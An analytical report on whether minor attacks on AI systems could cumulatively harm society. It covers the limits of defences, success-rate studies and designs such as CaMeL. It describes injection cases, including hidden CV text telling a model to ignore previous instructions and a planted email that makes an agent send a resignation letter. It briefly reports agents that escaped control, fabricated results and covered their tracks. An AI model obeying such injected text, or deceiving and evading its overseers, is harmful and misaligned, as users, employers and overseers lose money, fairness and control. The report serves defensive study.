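# Whether small, unpreventable attacks on AI systems could add up to large harm to society

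## What counts as an attack, a minor failure and a large harm

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it do something that its developer, operator or user did not allow. Some attackers persuade chatbots to write what their makers forbid. Others plant text in web pages and emails to take control of the AI systems that read them. No known defence stops every attempt. Most successful attacks do little damage individually. For example, someone obtains a forbidden paragraph, a company's confidential instructions leak, or a few hundred dollars go to the wrong account. It is an open question whether a very large number of such failures, spread over years, could seriously harm a whole society. People disagree partly because they count different things.

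### Models, agents and two kinds of attack

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. For example, a tenant might paste a landlord's letter into a chatbot and ask for a polite reply. If the model fails, the tenant gets a bad letter but can read it before sending.

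An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or spending money, often with little human oversight. If a traveller asks an agent to find a cheap train for Friday and buy the ticket, the agent searches, chooses, fills in the form and pays. A failure here can cost money before anyone checks the purchase. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports that agents are gaining the power to make financial decisions and move money, and that experts want limits and oversight to accompany that power.

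In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to break its own rules. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a fake doctor's note. The user says the note is a prop for a school play, the chatbot writes it, and the user hands it to an employer. The attacker is the user, and the harm depends on what the user does next.

A prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them. The standard everyday example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model cannot reliably distinguish the recruiter's instructions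 from the candidate's text, so it may comply, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. If it does, the employer and the other applicants lose out, though none of them did anything unusual.

The CV case is partly hypothetical, but attackers have used the same technique in practice. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that attackers extracted the hidden instructions behind Microsoft's New Bing search engine and stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. Mascellino's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. David C's rule of thumb is that an injection can do as much damage as an attacker could with direct access to the model's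 tools. By that rule, an injection can at worst spoil a hiring round when the model only scores CVs, but it can empty the account behind a payment card if the model has one.

Security researchers measure these attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts that work. The figure means little without the number of tries and the defences in place. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gives a rate of about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If each try had the same independent chance of working, the rate for a single try would be about 7%, so the same defence can look weak or fairly strong depending on which number a company publishes. This conversion is rough because real attackers learn from their failed tries. Success rates for prompt injection fell over 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Residual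 risk is the risk that remains after every practical defence is in place, and David C tells security teams to expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk.

### How small is minor, and how large is large

A minor failure is a successful attack whose direct harm is limited and repairable. A working definition might be harm that affects fewer than a hundred people, costs less than $100,000 and can be repaired within a month. Examples include the CV that reaches the interview pile and a hijacked payment of a few hundred dollars that the bank refunds. These thresholds are conventions, and changing any of them by a factor of ten would change the argument little.

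Large societal harm is harder to pin down. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, an article on the legal side of cyber insurance, points out that cyber incidents have no universal measure of impact of the kind that physical disasters have. The nearest thing to one is the severity scale of the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates incidents from category one, which starts at £100 million, to category five. The top category requires losses above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations, where an organisation counts as affected once it has lost £1,000, as IT Brew (2025) explained when the Centre announced the scale. Two conventional cyberattacks show where known cases fall:

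- The Centre put the 2025 ransomware attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op at £270 million to £440 million, which National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* describes as its first live assessment.
- The hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reached category three, the subject of the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*.

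Both were far from minor, and both fell short of the top of the scale.

At the category five boundary, the average loss is only about £37,000 per organisation, so a great many moderate losses can add up to a harm of national size. But the Centre rates events, and a year of unrelated small losses is not an event, so the Centre would not rate them, however large their total.

For harm that accumulates from many small attacks, $100 billion a year is a reasonable threshold for "large". The Consumer Federation of America estimated in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, or $1,009 per household. That total includes a large allowance for unreported crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (2026) received reports of only about $16 billion lost to fraud of every type. To reach the threshold, attacks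 on AI systems would have to cost about two-thirds as much as the estimated American loss from all online crime.

Harm also counts as large, whatever the financial loss, when millions of people lose a basic public service or when an institution becomes unable to do its work and has not recovered after a year or more. For example, a benefits office that can no longer tell genuine claims from false ones has suffered large harm even if it has wrongly paid out only modest sums.

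### Attacks, AI-assisted crime and agent misconduct

News reports often group three different things under AI risk: attacks on AI systems, crimes that people commit with the help of AI, and misconduct by AI agents that no outsider has tampered with. Only attacks on AI systems bear directly on this report's question.

The largest published figures are for AI-assisted crime. In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 complaints connected to AI, with losses of $893 million out of $20.9 billion for all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes criminals using cloned voices, fake profiles, celebrity videos and scripts from chat generators. None of these methods requires defeating a safeguard. A voice-cloning service that copies any voice a customer uploads is working as designed, even when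 the customer uses it for fraud.

Such a crime is relevant here only if an attack on a model made it possible. A swindler who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a script it had refused to write might qualify, but perhaps the swindler could have written the script unaided or used a model without that restriction, in which case the jailbreak only saved time. The FBI's label of "AI related" does not separate these cases, and Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-enabled crime is remain limited. The $893 million is therefore not an estimate of harm from attacks. It is not an upper limit either, since many victims never learn that AI played a part. The Consumer Federation of America gives $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, about seven times the FBI figure. The two organisations' overall totals differ by the same ratio, so the $6.3 billion looks like the FBI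 number scaled up for under-reporting, not a second measurement.

Agent misconduct has no outside attacker. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Two months earlier, The Decoder reported, the evaluation organisation METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes fabricating results or covering their tracks. These incidents are serious, but preventing them depends on how developers train and contain their agents. Even a perfect defence against strangers' instructions would not have stopped them. A customer who finds an unexplained payment needs a good log of what the agent read and did to tell whether it obeyed malicious instructions on a web page, misread the request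 or deliberately acted against it.

### The basic sum

The simplest estimate of the total harm from attacks is a multiplication:

yearly harm = uses per year × share of uses attacked × attack success rate × harm per success

Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out one billion tasks a day, that attackers target one task in 100,000, and that 1% of those attacks succeed. That makes 10,000 attacks and 100 successes a day, or 36,500 successes a year. If each success causes $500 of harm, the yearly total is about $18 million, less than a single mid-sized ransomware case can cost. That total would have to be about 5,500 times larger to reach $100 billion.

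| Term | Illustrative value | Value needed if this term alone grew |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion a day | 5.5 trillion a day |
| Share attacked | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 18 |
| Success rate | 1% | impossible: 100% gives only a factor of 100 |
| Harm per success | $500 | about $2.7 million |

Growth in use alone will not raise the number of tasks from a billion a day to 5.5 trillion. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so a billion tasks a day is already more than one per user. Agents that hand work to other agents could multiply that by ten or more, but 5.5 trillion would mean nearly 700 tasks a day for every person alive.

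The success rate has a hard upper limit. Even at the 50% that attackers reach with ten tries, the yearly total is about $900 million.

The average harm per successful attack could be higher than $500. Calculating total harm requires the mean loss, which a few enormous losses can pull far above the median. Imposter scams, in which a criminal poses as a bank or an official, offer a comparison. Quartz (2026) gives a median loss of $700 in 2025 among victims who lost money, which is close to $500, but the mean was much higher. Americans reported $3.5 billion in losses from about one million complaints, and roughly four in five complainants lost nothing, so the rest lost around $17,500 on average. Using that figure instead of $500 raises the yearly harm to about $640 million, which is still less than 1/150 of the marker, and spending limits on agents would keep it lower.

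The share of uses attacked is the least certain of the four terms and probably has the most room to grow. One poisoned web page can attack every agent that reads it at no extra cost to its author, so the share can rise steeply without more attackers. Fraud against people shows how common attacks can become once a criminal trade matures. In a poll that the Consumer Federation of America cites, 58% of American adults said they receive a suspected scam attempt every day. That rate is per person, not per message, so it does not translate directly into a share of tasks. Still, a share of one in 100,000 may reflect a criminal trade at an early stage.

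The terms can also grow together. If agents were used ten times as often, the share of uses attacked rose tenfold, the success rate rose fivefold and the harm per success rose elevenfold, total harm would be 5,500 times as large. None of these changes is far-fetched on its own. For all four to happen, though, operators would have to keep giving agents more money and more tasks while attacks on them became more common and more successful, and it is reasonable to doubt that they would.

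The multiplication also assumes that failures are separate and that damage does not accumulate. If one weakness let attackers into thousands of systems on the same day, the cost of each failure could rise well above $500, because banks and support desks can handle only so many repairs at once. A yearly total would also miss the most important harm if each year's damage left institutions a little weaker for the next.

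The main views differ largely over how much those omissions matter. On the accumulation view, small failures weaken society step by step until an ordinary shock does lasting damage. On the absorption view, people and institutions adapt, and repeated failures remain bearable. On the single-event view, most of the danger comes from a few severe failures and little from the sum of small ones.

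## Why attacks on language models cannot be fully prevented

All three views assume that some attacks will keep working, however much developers spend on defence. This assumption is based on how language models read text, and a long series of broken defences supports it. Researchers have also proved several impossibility theorems, but these are narrower than their titles suggest.

### Instructions and data in one stream

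A language model takes in its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and a web page the model has fetched are all part of that sequence. David C bases the NCSC's argument on this fact. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a programmer can ensure that it never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such division, so in the hiring example, nothing inside the model marks the recruiter's sentence as an order and the candidate's sentence as material to assess.

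Developers can train a model to give the recruiter's sentence priority, or put tags around the CV. Both measures help, but the tags are themselves text, and the priority is only a learned tendency that other text can outweigh. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tags and role labels as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

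David C treats prompt injection as a version of the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security. A confused deputy is a program with wide powers that uses them on behalf of someone who has few, like a porter who opens any flat for anyone with a convincing note. The usual cure is to make the program check whose authority it is acting on. A language model cannot do this reliably, because it has to work out who is speaking from text that the attacker may have written. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

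OpenAI takes nearly the same position about its own product, Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a second model to attack the agent and let it rehearse each attack in a simulator. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent against this class of attack and still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams against people. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in a browser it sells, though it has some reason to present the weakness as unavoidable.

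The structural argument is incomplete, because a model with no internal boundary between instructions and data might still confuse them very rarely. People hear instructions and other speech through the same ears and mostly tell them apart. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem properly, which leaves room for this possibility. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and does not assume that a solution exists.

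### What the proofs establish

The theorem of Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, concerns jailbreaks. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The model's probability distribution over text, P, has an ill-behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. The weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt is α. Safety training lowers α, but the theorem applies as long as α stays above zero.

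A prompt then works like evidence about which writer is at the keyboard. Each sentence in the style of the ill-behaved writer multiplies the odds on that writer, typically by e^β or more, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two apart. After n such sentences the odds have risen from about α to about αe^(βn). Once they are well above 1, the model behaves like its ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is enough:

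(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here ε is the remaining gap between the model's behaviour and the ill-behaved part's, on a scale from −1 to 1. The prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm, so making bad behaviour rarer helps the defender little. In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, those values give prompts of between one and seven sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add at most about 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture from their measurements that safety training makes bad behaviour more distinct as well as rarer, and so easier to trigger.

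The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the two writers stay distinguishable however long the text runs, that the ill-behaved one behaves badly after any prompt, and that nobody shortens or screens the prompt. Wolf and colleagues also could not extract an ill-behaved part from a real model, so they trained a stand-in. The traits they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from expert help with a crime. The theorem does not cover behaviour that training has removed completely.

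Wolf and colleagues do not consider screening, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient filter on prompts can work. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to open. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has enough computing time to open it, but a filter must be faster and use less computing than the model to be practical, so it cannot open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues also prove a similar result for filters that inspect the model's answers, even if those filters have more computing power than the model.

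Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A more serious limit is that Ball and colleagues construct a special model that opens the puzzles and follows the instructions inside. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, and they do not prove that any model on the market behaves this way. They reply that seemingly contrived weaknesses have been exploited in practice before, as in 2016, when a thief used a supposedly theoretical flaw to take more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their result on answers covers only harm that is hard to recognise. They point out that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

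Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the NCSC's argument itself into a theorem. They ask how well any detector could tell, from a model's internal representation of some text, whether the text came from the developer or from an outsider. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

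where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A TV of 0.98 leaves an error rate of 1%. For single words some overlap is certain, since "the" and "should" occur in orders and data alike. Deeper in the network, though, the model has combined each word with its position and context, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. A sceptic could reasonably reject that assumption, because the model's decisions take shape in those deeper layers.

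These worst-case results show that a bad prompt exists or that a guarantee does not. They don't estimate how likely an ordinary attacker is to find the prompt, how likely an ordinary user is to enter it by accident, or how much harm would result. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes the same limitation in a related family of theorems. Those theorems rule out a general procedure for certifying every system, but a restricted system may still be easy to check. Researchers have to try attacks to learn how often they succeed.

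### Measured success rates

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The original reports on most of these defences had put attackers' success rates near zero, but many of the original tests had replayed a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result, revised the wording and tried again.

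Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks more than 90% of the time. Two defences that add protective wording to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack beat both more than 95% of the time. It also raised the success rate against a model trained on earlier attacks from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors, which are separate programs that screen text for attacks, failed on more than 90% of attempts, and the fourth failed on 71%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

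Those numbers show what a determined attacker can do under favourable conditions. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, however much effort it took. A criminal attacking a commercial product gets less feedback. In the contest, a scenario counted as broken if even one of hundreds of people succeeded.

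Training a model on more attacks does not reliably make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a small model to resist attacks gathered by two different tools. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed 19 of 40 test cases at its worst, while the copy trained on 4,282 failed 11. The larger collection seems to have contained many rewordings of a few tricks. When the researchers rewarded variety in the attacks and changed the training method, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the same 40 cases, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

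The most detailed figures in this report on jailbreaks of 2026 models come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It first covered two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An attacking AI model worked through 7,826 forbidden requests without help from a human expert. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

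| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that revises its prompts in response to the model's answers | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working, but adaptive search still works, and when it succeeds, it usually does so within the first one or two revisions. Each "attempt" in the first row consists of several prompts, so the figure is not a rate per message. Fable 5's advantage came partly from answering only 56% of the prompts in the first two rows. Among the prompts that each model answered, the search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%).

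The study's rates are biased in both directions. Franco attacked the models without the monitoring and output filters that surround a commercial product, which makes the rates too high as a guide to real use. But the judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged, which biases the rates downward. The weak result for Fable 5.1 is also hard to interpret, because Franco used a newer attacking model in that round. A cleaner comparison would change one thing at a time, as Salbego (2026) does with 14 models in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*.

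Anthropic's own tests give some support to the result for Fable 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far against prompt injection on an external benchmark. A new release can evidently become better at resisting instructions from third parties while becoming worse at resisting its own users' attempts to trick it.

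Other 2026 results for prompt injection also show both progress and failure. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They succeeded against every model. In coding tasks, by contrast, Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5, down from 2.09% on Opus 4.8. On jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure excludes the effect of OpenAI's separate classifiers.

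Such figures become outdated within months. By November, Anthropic was on version 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that version's system card.

### Why the number of tries matters

A low success rate protects a target only if the attacker cannot keep trying. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

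| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate tenfold, the attacker has to try about ten times as often for the same chance of success. The extra attempts are a substantial obstacle for someone typing by hand, but only a small one for someone using a program to make them.

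Real tries are not independent, however, and repeating them can help an attacker much less than independence would predict. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single injection attempt worked 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth try. In the test, the attacker needed 200 tries to reach 78.6%. With safeguards on, the chance after 200 tries was 57.1%.

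The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose that attacks on one target in ten succeed 10% of the time, and attacks on the other nine always fail. The average success rate is 1%, as before, but 100 tries against each target break about 10% of them instead of 63%. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how often repeated tries succeed, and it can make the danger look larger than it is. However, attackers also learn from their failed tries, which makes later ones more likely to succeed.

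Defenders also have some control over n. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack and that their failed attempts leave traces, so an operator who logs failed tool calls may catch them early. This works best when one person repeatedly attacks one system, but an injection on a public web page spreads its attempts across everyone whose agent reads it. If 100 operators each have an agent that reads the page, and 1% of the agents follow the injected instructions, there is one victim on average, and each of the other operators sees at most one odd event.

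### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The strongest reply to all this is to accept that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. David C recommends such limits over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model, and passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have only the powers that party has. Under this rule, an agent could not make payments while reading mail from strangers, whatever the mail said.

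The system that David C points to first is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes. CaMeL splits the job:

1. One model sees the user's request and never the notes. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, fetch the report, send it.
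2. A second model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything.
3. A conventional program runs the steps and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before sending, it checks a rule, for example that confidential files may not go to an address from a document that outsiders can edit unless the user agrees.

Even if hidden text in the notes completely fools the second model, the text cannot add a step to the plan, because the first model wrote the plan without seeing the notes. Code enforces this limit, so it does not depend on the model's judgement.

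None of the three theorems rules this out. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which an external program authorises the actions. Ball and colleagues' result on answers applies where harm is hard to recognise, but a program can easily check whether an address is on an approved list.

The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It does worst when the right next step depends on the content of untrusted text, as when a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in an email. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict ones interrupt the user with requests for approval. People who see many such requests tend to click yes. Großmann cites research on agents which similarly found that fixed policies either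 let through attacks that manipulate the context or block legitimate requests.

Some harms remain no matter how good the rules are. An attacker who cannot change the agent's plan can still corrupt a value inside it, so the agent may return a false summary or book the wrong hotel. In the hiring example, the model's only task is to judge the candidate's text, so hidden text can raise the score without the model using any tools. Restricting tools helps even less against jailbreaks, because the harmful output is often the answer itself.

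The test evidence is weaker than the guarantees might suggest. AgentDojo is a fixed benchmark of the kind that misled the designers of earlier defences. This matters less for rules enforced by code than for behaviour a model has learned, but the code can contain errors and the rules can fail to cover some attacks. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment. Even if those attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

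### What "cannot be fully prevented" means

No known method reduces the chance of a successful attack to zero for a general-purpose model that reads text from strangers or takes requests from the public. There are good reasons, though not proof, to expect that no method will do so for models of current design. A different design might avoid the problem, such as one that processes trusted and untrusted text through separate channels, which Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem. Such a model would also have to be useful enough for people to adopt it.

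Although attacks on language models cannot be fully prevented, they can be made less likely to succeed, and a successful attack need not cause all the harm the attacker wants. Fixed disguises that were once a standard way to jailbreak a model now fail more than 99% of the time against the models that Franco tested. Ordinary code can also limit what a fooled model does. For example, a bank cannot guarantee that no web page will ever persuade its agent to try to send more than $200 a day to a new payee, but a few lines of code can guarantee that the agent never exceeds that limit.

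## The view that small failures weaken society until it breaks

A spending limit caps what one fooled agent can lose, but attackers will go on to fool other agents. On the accumulation view, the losses that such limits don't prevent gradually weaken society until it can't withstand an ordinary shock. Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most developed case for this view in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. The paper covers AI-related harm of every kind, and attacks on AI systems are only a small part of it.

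### The hypothesis and its four steps

Kasirzadeh writes about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Most writers on the subject imagine a sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing the world's resources to pursue some goal. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and presents an accumulative hypothesis alongside it, in which smaller disruptions build up over time, "weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Resilience here is the ability to absorb a shock and return to normal. Small failures therefore contribute to collapse indirectly, by reducing the size of the shock needed to cause it.

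The argument has four steps:

1. Initial disturbances. Many AI systems cause local trouble, each in its own way. For example, a bug in one model makes the programs that depend on it fail.
2. Spread. The trouble travels along connections, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. It usually reaches a cluster of closely linked systems and leaves others alone.
3. Mutual amplification. Disturbances from different clusters meet and make each other worse.
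4. Loss of self-correction. As damage builds up, society becomes less able to repair it, so each new disturbance is more likely to feed existing problems than to fade.

Attacks on AI systems could follow this path. Suppose hidden text on web pages keeps making shopping agents pay the wrong people. The customers ask their banks for refunds, which adds to the work of the banks' fraud desks. Other criminals use jailbroken models to write convincing false refund claims. These delay the genuine claims, and as the backlog grows, more false claims get through. Experienced investigators resign, and the next wave of hijacked payments costs the banks more than the last.

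Few people would dispute the first two steps, since power grids and financial markets have both suffered cascades of this kind. The third has less evidence behind it. Großmann cites research on predictive policing, in which a model sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the model then sends still more. This loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. But it involves one system reacting to the results of its own output, whereas the third step requires different kinds of trouble to make each other worse.

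The argument depends most on the fourth step. In Kasirzadeh's chart of the accumulative path, the line zigzags upwards because societies partly recover between disruptions. The hypothesis therefore allows for recovery and requires only that it remain incomplete, but Kasirzadeh offers no measurements to show that it does.

### The comparison with greenhouse gases

Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change. Each greenhouse gas emission seems minor, but together they change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. The comparison shows that a total can be harmful even if each part is harmless. It also explains why nobody stops, since no single emitter makes a noticeable difference.

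The comparison with carbon dioxide, however, holds only for failures whose harm lasts. Carbon dioxide builds up because natural processes remove it slowly, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. When a bank refunds a hijacked payment of $500, it removes most of the harm within weeks.

Stolen personal data is probably the best example. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that details people share for separate tasks can become more revealing when someone combines them. They are writing about everyday use of AI, but the point applies equally to theft. Suppose an attacker gets a woman's address from a delivery agent, her date of birth from a clinic's chatbot and the name of her bank from an email assistant. Each leak is minor, but together they may be enough to impersonate her, and she can't change her date of birth as she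 could a password. Lost trust may also persist, if people never return to an online service after one bad experience.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants, agents and connected devices run much of daily life by 2040, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Few of the scenario's problems come from attacks on AI systems.

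| Part of the scenario | What has happened by 2040 | Does it come from attacks on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Mostly not: propagandists can use AI that works as designed. Hijacked assistants would count |
| Insecurity: digital | Criminals break into smart home devices, steal identities and run AI-powered networks of hijacked machines | Partly: yes where the device is itself an AI system |
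| Insecurity: biological | Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens | Only if they had to jailbreak a model to get help |
| Insecurity: knowledge | People cannot tell genuine records and messages from fakes | Mostly not |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Mass surveillance spreads to democracies, and people censor themselves | No |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | No |
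| Rights infringement | AI systems collect private data routinely and profile people unfairly | Mostly not |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that governments struggle to restore order. AI errors that were once minor grow worse in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications. Every government is absorbed in its own crisis, so nobody coordinates a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

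This sequence does not show that small failures are enough to break a society. Early in the paper Kasirzadeh writes that once systems are fragile, "a modest perturbation" could start the cascade, but the scenario uses a simultaneous blackout on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. It does not consider the same blackout in a society without the earlier damage, or an ordinary storm outage in a society with it, so readers cannot separate the two causes. The earlier damage could plausibly hinder the recovery, since a distrustful population is harder to organise in an emergency. But a supporter of the single-event view could accept this and still say that the blackout did most of the harm.

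The scenario provides even less support for the claim that attacks on AI systems drive the process. The attackers who start the collapse use AI, but their target is the power grid. Without any attacks on AI systems, the story would still include the job losses, the surveillance and the rival trade blocs. Other researchers also treat accumulation as mostly happening without attackers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the intent behind this kind of risk as "Unintentional", and its worked example starts with AI displacing human labour.

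The hypothesis also depends on a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh leaves estimating it to other work, but lists in a note what an estimate would require, including expert judgement, historical precedents and regular updating. This is understandable in a philosophical paper, and a threshold can exist before anyone has measured it. But without even a rough value, nobody can tell whether current harm is 1% or 90% of the way to the threshold. Decades of calm also can't count against the hypothesis, because society might always be just short of the threshold.

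### How weakness could go unnoticed

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, uses financial crises to explain why people might not notice society becoming more fragile. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point.

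Refunds could hide weakness in the same way. A customer whose AI agent pays a thief gets the money back and forgets about it, and nobody outside the bank learns how much of the bank's ability to absorb losses is gone. This is a more convincing account of how small failures could add up than the 2040 scenario, because it requires no extraordinary attack and has a precedent.

The precedent differs from the accumulation view in that the banks chose to run down their reserves, rather than losing them to small failures. That choice looked safe because small failures were easy to cover. The equivalent danger with AI would be that companies, seeing only bearable losses, give agents larger budgets and drop the human checks. The harm would then come from overconfidence, and attacks would contribute mainly by having seemed manageable.

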